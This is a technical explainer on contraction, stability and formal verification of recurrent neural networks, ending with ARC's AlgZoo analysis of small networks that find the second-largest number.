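Weaker forms of contraction are compatible with memory. With inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, the one-bit memory stays at 0.6 or above if it starts there. In this region, the slope of the update map is at most $1.5\,(1 - \tanh^2 0.7) \approx 0.952$, so any two states come at least 4.8% closer at each step. By symmetry, the same holds for states of −0.6 or less. The network therefore forgets small disturbances on either side while keeping the bit. The proof needs the invariant as well as the slope bound, because the bound is guaranteed only while the state stays in the region.

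A network that stores a continuous quantity can contract only in some directions. A line attractor, for example, corrects errors across the line but preserves errors along it. An LSTM counter with a forget gate of 1 likewise keeps two different counts apart indefinitely.

### Training networks that must contract

Miller and Hardt imposed contraction during training. After each update of a plain network's weights, they reduced any singular value of $W_h$ that had reached 1, to bring the norm back below 1. The LSTM needs stricter conditions because its gates also depend on the previous output. If $f$ is an upper limit on the forget gate, the absolute weights in each row of the recurrent matrices must add up to less than $1-f$ for the input and output gates, at most $(1-f)/4$ for the candidate, and less than $(1-f)^2$ for the forget gate. With $f = 0.9$, these limits are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01,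 so the previous output can hardly influence the gates.

They compared networks with and without these constraints. Higher scores are better for slot-filling, which means labelling words such as the destination in a travel request, and lower scores are better for the other tasks.

| Task | Plain | Plain, contracting | LSTM | LSTM, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
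| Slot-filling (F1) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (bits) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Contraction barely hurt the plain networks' performance, but the LSTM lost much of its advantage on words and all of it on characters. Part of this drop may be because Miller and Hardt tuned the training settings only for the unconstrained networks.

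They also argue that requiring contraction loses less accuracy than this comparison suggests, because the unconstrained LSTMs already contract on real text. Using inputs from the data, they searched for the pairs of states that moved furthest apart, and found contraction over blocks of about 80 characters or 100 words. This is not a proof, because a search can miss the worst pair. Contraction over 80 steps also lets a difference between states persist or even grow for dozens of steps, which the imposed conditions restrict much more tightly. Those conditions therefore do reduce accuracy, though looser ones might not.

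Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks trained in practice. This may be true of tasks like theirs, but not of the parity network that van Rossem and Saxe trained, because changing the first symbol of a sequence always changes its parity.

### Contraction built into the weights

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid the need to correct the weights after each training step. In slightly adapted notation, their network has the form

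$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h, \qquad w_t = \sigma(D w_t + C h_{t-1} + E x_t + b_w)$$

The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of its equation, so this layer computes a fixed point, as a deep equilibrium model does. The network contracts if a certain matrix built from its weights is positive definite, meaning that all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive. Revay and colleagues guarantee this by starting from an arbitrary matrix $X$, forming $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ with a small positive $\epsilon$, and calculating the weights from its blocks. That matrix is always positive definite, just as $z^2 + \epsilon$ is positive for every number $z$. Ordinary gradient descent can then change $X$ freely, and every network it produces contracts. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the same condition ensures that the equation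 for $w_t$ has a single solution.

Earlier methods had to satisfy matrix inequalities at every training step, which limited them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues trained networks with about 118,000 parameters on recordings of vibrations in an F-16 fighter jet. Their design includes every stable linear system and all previously known families of contracting recurrent networks, so it restricts the network less than a simple limit on the norm does. The user can also limit how sensitive the network is to its inputs. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey of ways to learn models of physical systems, covers these networks among the architectures designed for control.

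Kozachkov and colleagues build large networks from smaller ones that contract. Connecting stable parts can make the whole unstable. For example, let $x$ and $y$ be the differences between two runs of a pair of units in continuous time. Each unit contracts on its own, with $\dot x = -x$ and $\dot y = -y$. If each then excites the other with strength 2, the equations become $\dot x = -x + 2y$ and $\dot y = -y + 2x$, and a difference with $x = y$ grows exponentially. Reversing the sign of one connection solves the problem:

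$$\dot x = -x + 2y, \qquad \dot y = -y - 2x, \qquad \tfrac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(x^2 + y^2) = -(x^2 + y^2)$$

The two cross terms cancel, so the connections do not affect the rate of contraction, however strong they are. Kozachkov and colleagues generalise this to whole networks with different distance measures, in a form that allows the connection weights to be trained freely.

The cancellation depends on continuous time. When a computer simulates these equations in steps of length $\Delta$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - 2\Delta + 5\Delta^2$, which is below 1 only if $\Delta$ is below 0.4. A guarantee for the program therefore also requires checking the step size.

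In one version, Kozachkov and colleagues generated the parts randomly, kept them fixed, and trained only the connections between them. They tested their assemblies by classifying images that arrive one pixel at a time, and reported a new record among recurrent networks with stability constraints. A record within that group doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

### Certificates of sensitivity

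Contraction gives a crude limit on how far an error in the input can change the output. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) calculates a tighter limit for a trained network by bounding its Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which a change of size $\delta$ in the inputs and starting state changes the output by at most $L\delta$.

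1. Unroll the network over $N$ steps into a feed-forward network with $N$ layers.
2. For each unit, let $\Delta v$ be the change in what enters the activation function and $\Delta w$ the change in what comes out. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, $\Delta w\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$.
3. Find the smallest $L$ for which a weighted sum of these inequalities proves the bound. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve.

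The inequality in the second step over-approximates tanh by allowing every function with slopes between 0 and 1, so the resulting $L$ is valid but may be too large.

They tested the method on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To measure how tight the certified bound was, they used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging changes, which gives a lower bound on $L$. The certified bound was less than 1% above this lower bound at one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. Ten million random trials consistently underestimated the sensitivity, and by more for longer sequences. Restricting the inputs to their normal range improved the certified bound by only 1.1% on average.

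Training kept the norm of $W_h$ below 1 in all these networks, so the results don't show how tight the method is for networks trained without that constraint. Hamelbeck and Schiffer don't state how many hidden units the networks had. For $m$ inputs, $n$ units and $N$ steps, the program's matrix has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows, which comes to 2,320 for three inputs, 20 units and 100 steps. Revay and colleagues warn that semidefinite methods are hard to scale to large networks.

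Revay and colleagues' bound compares whole sequences, while Hamelbeck and Schiffer's applies to the last output. Suppose two successive inputs change by 4 and 3, and the outputs change by 5 and 0. Over the whole sequence, the ratio of the changes is 5/5 = 1, but the first output changes 1.25 times as much as the first input, the only one that could have affected it. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's bound is safer for a controller that acts on each output.

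### When the state itself converges

Contraction makes two runs with the same inputs approach each other, but it doesn't make either of them settle down. Chang's paper offers a theorem about when a single run does. It uses reverse martingales, random sequences in which the best estimate of the present value, given all later ones, is the next value:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid h_{t+1}, h_{t+2}, \dots] = h_{t+1}$$

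Such sequences converge with probability 1. Chang allows a difference between the two sides, called the drift, and proves that the state still converges if the average sizes of the drift have a finite sum over infinitely many steps. The theorem also assumes contraction and inputs with a finite average size, and it requires $h_{t+1}$ to contain all the information about $h_t$ in the later states.

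The result depends on the condition on the drift. The network $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1x_t$ contracts, but with independent random inputs its state fluctuates forever, as Chang acknowledges for averages of this kind. Chang's main example of convergence is the running mean, $h_t = (1 - \tfrac1t)h_{t-1} + \tfrac1t x_t$, which gives each new input less weight than the last. An ordinary trained network has fixed weights and doesn't do this. The running mean also falls outside the theorem's contraction condition, because its factor $1 - \tfrac1t$ approaches 1, so Chang proves that case separately.

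For a plain tanh network with bounded inputs, one can work out exactly when the state converges. Solving the update for the input gives

$$W_x x_t = \mathrm{artanh}(h_t) - W_h h_{t-1} - b$$

If the state converges, so does the right-hand side, and therefore the weighted input $W_x x_t$ must converge too. Conversely, if the weighted input converges, contraction alone makes the state converge. So for these networks the theorem covers only cases that a simpler argument already handles.

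Chang's experiments don't show that trained networks meet the drift condition. Chang trained a second network to estimate $h_t$ from $h_{t+1}$ and added its error to the main network's training loss. The total error was 9.2 over 50 steps, 18.5 over 100 and 34.1 over 200, so the error per step hardly fell. If the state were settling, $h_{t+1}$ would become a better estimate of $h_t$ over time, and the error per step should approach zero. Chang recommends checking the total drift, which the theorem uses, but Chang's tables give this error instead.

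LSTMs often fail the contraction condition as well. Chang says the theorem does not apply when a forget gate saturates at 1, which is common in tasks with long memory. Keeping the forget gates below 1 is not enough, because the gates depend on the previous output, so Miller and Hardt had to limit all four recurrent matrices.

The extra training loss may still be useful in practice. On records of 8,000 intensive-care patients, it hardly changed how accurately the network predicted deaths, but the first hour in which the state changed by 0.05 or less came at 21.6 hours on average instead of 34.7. Chang interprets this as a stable summary of the patient 13 hours earlier. But one small change doesn't mean the state has settled, because a new laboratory result could move it again an hour later.

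## Proving bounds on every reachable state

Contraction limits how far apart two runs can be, but not which states they can reach. Safety properties usually concern the reachable states, for instance whether any permitted input can push an output above some limit, so proving one requires a statement that holds for every reachable state. For a network with more than a few units, a computer has to do most of the proof.

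### Copying the network once per step

The most direct method is to unroll the recurrent network into a feed-forward network, which has no memory. Unrolling makes a copy of the network for every step and feeds the hidden state of each copy into the next. A feed-forward verifier takes a network and some conditions on its inputs and outputs, and either finds an input that meets them or proves that there is none. For example, unrolling five steps of the toy accumulator $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ gives five connected copies with five inputs, and the verifier can check whether any inputs between −3 and 3 produce an output of 16. The answer also holds for the recurrent network, because the unrolled version computes the same thing. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's sensitivity certificates also start with unrolling.

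Verification can be slow because each ReLU unit can be on or off at each step, so eight units over 20 steps have $2^{160}$ possible patterns. A verifier can usually rule out most of them quickly, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units times the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly squares it.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a proof that verifying feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode logic puzzles. The sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r)$ equals 0.5 only when $r$ is 0 or 1, so requiring an output of 0.5 forces the input $r$ to be a yes-or-no choice. The verifier then has to search for a combination of choices that solves the puzzle.

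Bollig also shows that if the input can have any length, no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network with a sigmoid output, whether the network accepts any sequence at all. In the proof, the hidden state tracks the state probabilities of a probabilistic automaton, and the corresponding question about those automata is known to be undecidable. Like the undecidability results of Marzouk and de la Higuera, this result assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't rule out a proof for a particular network.

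### Proof by induction

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by using an inductive invariant. For the accumulator with inputs between −3 and 3, the claim to prove is the earlier bound, $h_t \le 3t$. It holds at the start, since $h_0 = 0$. If it holds after step $t-1$, then

$$h_{t-1} + x_t \;\le\; 3(t-1) + 3 \;=\; 3t$$

ReLU leaves this sum unchanged or replaces it with 0, so $h_t \le 3t$ as well. An output of 16 within five steps is therefore impossible. (The bound depends on the step number, but one can treat $t$ as an extra entry of the state that increases by 1 at each update.)

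To let a computer do this, they build a "snapshot" network that performs a single update. The previous state and the step number become ordinary inputs, so the snapshot has only one more neuron than the original network, however many steps the property covers. The verifier answers two questions about it:

1. Is there a step $t$, a previous state of at most $3(t-1)$ and an input between −3 and 3 for which the new state exceeds $3t$? If not, every update preserves the bound.
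2. Is there a step from 1 to 5, with the same limits on the previous state and the input, for which the output is 16 or more? If not, the property holds.

The snapshot over-approximates the network, because it allows every previous state below the bound, including states that no input sequence produces.

A person can guess the slope of 3 here, but the program has to search for it. If the first question turns up a violation, the bound is too tight and the program tries a larger slope. If the bound passes but is too weak to exclude an output of 16, the program tries a smaller slope. Each step halves the range of candidates. Starting from slopes between 0 and 8, the search would go as follows.

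| Slope | Does every update preserve the bound? | Largest output allowed at step 5 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 16 + 3 = 19 | Tighten |
| 2 | No, because 0 can go to 3 in the first step | – | Loosen |
| 3 | Yes | 12 + 3 = 15 | Stop, property proved |

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would have worked. The search can fail, either because the property is false or because no straight-line bound can prove it.

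### When units affect each other

With several recurrent units in a layer, a bound on one unit can depend on the bound on another. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with two units that start at 0 and follow

$$u_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - x), \qquad u_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-u_1 + u_2 + x)$$

where the dash marks the new value, $x$ is again between −3 and 3, and the horizon is three steps. Unit 2 can rise by at most 3 per step, because $u_1$ is never negative and can only pull it down. So $3t$ is a valid bound for unit 2. (The paper uses a slope of 2, but a first input of 3 already takes unit 2 from 0 to 3.)

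Suppose the candidate bound for unit 1 is $8t$. The table checks it, given the bound on unit 2.

| Step | Most that unit 1 can be before | Most that unit 2 can be before | Most that unit 1 can be after | Bound to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 25 | 24 |

The proof fails at the third step. If the slope for unit 1 is $\alpha$, the induction step requires $\alpha(t-1) + 3(t-1) + 3 \le \alpha t$, which simplifies to $\alpha \ge 3t$. The slope must therefore be at least 9 for three steps and at least $3T$ for a horizon of $T$ steps, so a longer horizon weakens the bound even for the early steps.

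The slope of 9 gives a limit of 27 after three steps, but the true maximum is 9, reached when all three inputs are −3. The limit is loose because the proof bounds each unit separately. It therefore covers cases where unit 1 received inputs of −3 and unit 2 received inputs of 3, although both units get the same input. A curved bound, $1.5\,t(t+1)$, would also pass the induction step and would give 18 after three steps, whatever the horizon. Jacoby and colleagues use linear bounds because most feed-forward verifiers accept only linear conditions.

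Adjusting one slope at a time could take a long time, since each change can invalidate the others. The method therefore solves for all the slopes in a layer at once, using a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver either returns slopes that satisfy every induction condition or proves that none exist. If the resulting bounds are too weak to prove the property, the program runs again with the added requirement that they be tighter. In a network with several recurrent layers, the method works through them in order and uses the bounds from earlier layers to prove those for later ones.

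### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested their program, RnnVerify, on six networks trained to recognise 20 speakers. Each network had about 220 neurons, most of them without memory, arranged in one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 units, followed by five ordinary layers. For 25 input points and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, they asked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first.

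This gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved that the change was impossible in 1,919 of them, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive, so the network may be vulnerable or the linear bounds may have been too weak. The median query took about five seconds and the slowest about an hour and a half. Checking induction steps took 85% of the time.

On a smaller network, RnnVerify used induction to solve a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while an existing tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. Induction handles long horizons better, at least on small networks like this one.

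The proofs establish only a limited form of robustness in speaker recognition. Each test repeated one fixed input at every step, apart from the small permitted changes, unlike real speech. Each query compared only the top two speakers, so a proof doesn't rule out one of the other 18 scoring higher than both.

RnnVerify proved fewer properties at longer horizons because its bounds keep growing, while the units' actual values usually don't. For example, if the inputs to the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ are at most 3, the best linear bound is $3t$, which allows a value of 60 at step 20. But the constant bound $h \le 6$ is also an inductive invariant, since $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$, so it holds at every step. Better results would need a wider choice of bounds that includes constants like this one.

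Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, verify agents whose controller is a recurrent ReLU network and whose environment can respond in more than one way. They present the first sound algorithm for proving properties of such systems over unlimited time. A sound algorithm proves only true properties, though it may fail to prove some of them.

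### Computing the reachable states step by step

One can calculate a set that contains all possible states after one step, then apply the update map to that set to get the next one, instead of guessing a bound and checking it. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) does this for ReLU networks with star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus weighted combinations of fixed directions, with linear inequalities that limit the weights. Multiplying the set by a weight matrix or adding a set of possible inputs gives another star set, so these operations are exact and take little compute.

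ReLU increases the number of sets the exact method has to track. If a unit's value can be either positive or negative, the method splits the set in two. In the accumulator, the first sum lies between −3 and 3. The negative half becomes the single state 0, and the positive half stays as the interval from 0 to 3. Each piece splits again at the next step, giving four pieces after two steps, although together they cover only the interval from 0 to 6. With $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, the method can produce up to $2^{Tn + p}$ pieces after $T$ steps. For eight hidden units and five steps, the hidden units alone can produce about a trillion.

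Tran and colleagues also offer a faster version that over-approximates. They report that the exact method was 10 times as fast as earlier tools, and the over-approximating one 100 to 5,000 times as fast. Given enough time, the exact method can settle any query, while the faster one can only prove safety or return no answer.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids the growing list of pieces by using hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope describes many pieces at once, using continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables that are either −1 or 1. Each activation that might be on or off adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations, so the description grows by a fixed amount each time instead of doubling. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region is still difficult, because the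 solver has to search over the values of the binary variables.

To limit that search, Zhang and Xu treat only some activations exactly. When an activation's input ranges from a negative $\alpha$ to a positive $\beta$, they can replace the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle that encloses it, which needs no switch. The triangle's area is $-\alpha\beta/2$. For a range of −3 to 3, the area is 4.5, and the triangle allows an input of 0 to produce any output from 0 to 1.5. For a range of −0.1 to 3, the area is only 0.15, so replacing that ReLU usually loses little precision. They keep the activations with the largest areas exact, up to a limit that the user sets, and replace the rest with triangles. Raising the limit never makes the result looser.

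The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with four units imitates the carts, and one with eight units controls them. By the fifth step, only nine activations could be either on or off, so nine switches gave the exact set of reachable positions and speeds. With two switches, the sets were visibly larger but still contained the exact ones. The method also runs backwards and finds all the starting states that lead to an unsafe region. The guarantee applies to the network that imitates the carts, so if real carts behave differently, they could enter a region that the proof excludes.

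### Bounds for LSTMs

LSTMs are harder to verify than ReLU networks because their gates multiply curved functions. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) enclose each product, such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, between a lower and an upper plane.

1. Sample 100 points in the range of possible values of $x$ and $y$.
2. Find the plane that fits most closely beneath the function at these points.
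3. Calculate where the plane rises furthest above the function anywhere in the range, and lower the plane by that amount.

The plane from the second step might cut through the function between the samples. The third step uses calculus to find the worst point in the whole range, so the final plane is a guaranteed bound. Sampling affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is true.

The tightest plane for each operation need not give the best result for the whole network. The program therefore computes five valid planes for each bound and takes a weighted average, using gradient descent to adjust the weights to prove the property in question. Every such average is also a valid bound, so the choice of weights cannot make the proof wrong.

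The table shows the share of 100 handwritten digits for which Ryou and colleagues proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.01 can't change the LSTM's answer. The LSTM reads each image in slices, one per step.

| Slices | Layers | Units per layer | Single planes | Adjusted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

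Widening the layers did not lower the success rate, but going from four steps to seven cut it sharply, because the looseness of each step's bounds carries over into the next. On ten images with seven slices, where only the first slice could change, the program took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with adjusted averages. An earlier tool, POPQORN, took 2,160 seconds and certified smaller changes.

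They also verified networks that recognise spoken words, including the processing that turns sound into frequencies. For a network with two LSTM layers of 50 units and a vocabulary of 35 words, they proved robustness for 46% of recordings when the noise was 100 decibels quieter than the signal, or at most 1/100,000 of the recording's peak. The smallest possible change in a 16-bit audio file is about three times as large, even when the recording is at full volume. On a simpler task with ten spoken digits, they tested noise up to −70 decibels, about 30 times as strong as in the 35-word task.

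### The largest network verified so far

The largest recurrent network with a proof of this kind appears to be another LSTM from Ryou and colleagues, although newer verifiers may have handled larger ones. It has four layers of 256 units and recognises six human activities with 88% accuracy from motion-sensor recordings of up to six seconds, divided into half-second windows. Ryou and colleagues again proved local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to the sensor readings can alter the predicted activity, for many of the 100 correctly classified recordings they tried.

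The network has roughly two million weights, while the looped language model Huginn has 3.5 billion. The difference in properties matters at least as much as the difference in size. A robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one recording. It doesn't establish that the original answer was right, so researchers start from correctly classified examples.

The methods differ in the kind of network they can handle and in how tight their results are.

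| Work | Recurrent units | Steps | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | 2 to 8 ReLU units per layer | 2 to 20 in the main tests | Separate linear bounds, looser at longer horizons |
| Zhang and Xu | 4 + 8 ReLU units | 5 | Exact, or looser with fewer switches |
| Ryou and colleagues | 4 layers of 256 LSTM units | Up to 6 seconds of data | Flat planes, with looseness that builds up over steps |

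Exact results are available only for very small networks over a few steps. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' surrogate automata can search larger networks for violations but can't prove there are none.

### Using known structure to choose the invariant

If researchers know that a network stores its decision at one of two stable points, they could use those points to propose an invariant instead of searching for one without guidance. The closest published case seems to be *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, in which Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied small ReLU networks trained on a neuroscience task. In this task, dots on a screen move noisily left or right, and the subject must report their overall direction.

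A trial lasts 110 steps and has three phases: waiting, watching the dots, and responding. The inputs are constant for the first ten steps, so one can compute the resulting state in advance. In each later phase, the same conditions on the input apply for many steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a separate invariant for each phase, starting from the states the network can be in when the phase begins. A single invariant for the whole trial would also have to allow for the change of behaviour between phases. They combine these invariants with reachable sets, which are exact for the first steps and approximate afterwards, and refine the approximation where it is too coarse. They also train the networks to be easier to verify.

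The phases are real structure and make the proof easier, but they come from the experiment's design, so nobody had to inspect the hidden states to find them. No published proof of this kind appears to start from fixed points, a slow manifold or any other structure found inside a trained network.

The same paper uses verification to help interpret the network. One property to verify is that the network always chooses correctly when the average evidence is strong enough. A counterexample would count against the theory that the network adds up all the evidence over time, as a line attractor would. Another property concerns whether a single strong sample can trigger a choice when all the other evidence points the other way. A verifier can search for such a trial even if the recorded runs never include one.

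### From recorded states to a closed region

A region drawn around the states visited in recorded runs is a candidate invariant, but it usually isn't closed, meaning that some permitted input takes a state inside it to a state outside. Suppose that the one-bit memory $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ starts at 0.859 with inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, and that the region drawn around its recorded states is the interval from 0.75 to 0.90. Three inputs of −0.2 in a row take the state to 0.735, outside the region.

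Widening the region just enough to include the new states doesn't solve the problem. An input of −0.2 takes 0.75 to 0.728, then 0.728 to 0.712, and so on, so a state at each new edge still moves slightly outside the region. The region has to extend beyond the states that escape, but widening it too much also fails. The table shows what the worst input, −0.2, does at different lower edges. The edge at 0.60 belongs to the invariant already proved for this memory. An upper edge of 0.92 works with either of the lower edges that hold.

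| Lower edge | Next state | Does the edge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.728 | No |
| 0.64 | 0.641 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.604 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.380 | No |

The fixed points explain the pattern. With the input held at −0.2, the network has a stable point at about 0.65 and an unstable one at about 0.50. Between them, the update map moves the state up, so an edge placed there holds. Below 0.50, it moves the state down, and the network loses the bit if the input persists. Searching for fixed points at the extreme inputs would therefore have given the right range for the edge without trial and error.

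In a network with many units, the edge of the region is a surface instead of a single number, so checking a few points on it is not enough. A box around the recorded states has corners that no run visits, and the network may leave the box from one of them. As before, the final check requires a feed-forward verifier to show that, from every state in the region, every permitted input keeps the network inside it. If the check fails, the verifier returns a state in the region and an input that leads out of it. The network may never reach that state, so the failure means that the region needs changing, not necessarily that the network is unsafe.

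## From understanding to a prediction of accuracy: networks that find the second-largest number

A verifier's proof concerns the worst permitted input. Someone who understands a network should also be able to calculate from its weights how often it is right, without running it on examples. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, set a test of this with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

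These networks follow

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

After the last of $n$ inputs, a matrix $W_o$ turns the state into $n$ scores, one for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with $d$ hidden units has $d^2 + d + nd$ parameters. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. ARC analysed three of these networks and built a better version of each by hand.

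| Units | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No | 99%, with 22 units |

### Two inputs and two units

The hand-built network for two inputs has the weights

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

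Suppose the inputs are 1.5 and 0.4. The first input changes the state from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0). At the second step, the weighted sums are −1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1 and 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the state becomes (0, 1.1). The scores are −1.1 and 1.1. The network picks the second position because its score is higher, and this is correct because 0.4 is the smaller number.

The same calculation works for any two inputs. The units end up holding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so the scores are $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the higher score always belongs to the smaller input.

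After a harmless rescaling of its units, the trained network has weights with the same signs but slightly different sizes. The difference between its two scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, a comparison of two coefficients is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other two contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the answer should change. There the difference between the scores is $a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The answer therefore changes at a line that is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the network is wrong between that line and the correct one. Pairs of Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that these two slivers take up:

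$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate, because it deduces the accuracy from the structure of the network instead of inferring it from sampled runs. A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For example, one could estimate the ten-input network's accuracy at 10% simply because the network chooses between ten positions. ARC therefore judges these estimates by two standards.

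The more practical standard compares the estimate with sampling. Estimating a network's true accuracy $p$ from $N$ random runs gives a mean squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For the 432-parameter network, an estimate from 10,000 runs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 29 million multiplications. A good mechanistic estimate would be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, connects the principle with a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Since any single estimate could be close by luck, the method has to do well on average over many networks. An easy way to get many networks is to add random noise to the weights of one.

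The stricter standard is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. Checking a fact that had a 1 in $2^k$ chance of being true adds $k$ bits. Any remaining gap between the estimated and real accuracy adds more. ARC's tally for the smallest network follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
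| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That two coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048, in two wedges | 22 |
| Gap between the estimate and the real accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC did not measure that number, but argues that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges almost equal. Whether the network is fully understood therefore depends partly on judgement, even for a network with ten parameters.

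Going through the wedges one by one works only because there are six. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, but an explanation may use no more bits than the weights do. At 32 bits each, 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that uses even one bit per region would soon exceed the limit. It would also take more computation than sampling.

ARC used approximate symmetries of the 32-parameter network to reduce the number of cases. The hand-built two-unit network has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the two units and the two scores, so half of the cases follow from the other half. With such shortcuts, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on the 32-parameter network. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one.

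### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

In the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for units with a recognisable job. It found two, here called $a$ and $b$, that receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - b)$$

where the dash marks the new value and $x$ is the current input. The sum $a + b$ is always the largest input so far, or 0 if no input has been positive.

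The proof is by induction. Let $m$ be the largest of 0 and the inputs so far. At the start, $a + b$ and $m$ are both 0. If $a + b = m$ before an update with input $x$, then $a' = m$, because $m$ is never negative, and $b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m) = \max(x, m) - m$. The new sum is $\max(x, m)$, the new maximum. Here is a run with the inputs 0.5, 2 and 1.

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
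| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After each step, $a$ holds the previous maximum and $b$ holds how much the new input exceeds it. If we treat $m$ as an extra entry of the state, $a + b = m$ is an inductive invariant, and it holds for sequences of any length.

Three more units build on this pair. Two of them follow approximately

$$c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - x), \qquad d' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - x)$$

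On the third input of the example, $c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - 1) = 0$ and $d' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. Adding the current input, 1, to each gives 1, the maximum with the previous input left out, and 2, the maximum of all three inputs. The last of the three units leaves out the input two steps before the current one. Leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest value, so these maxima are useful for finding the second-largest number.

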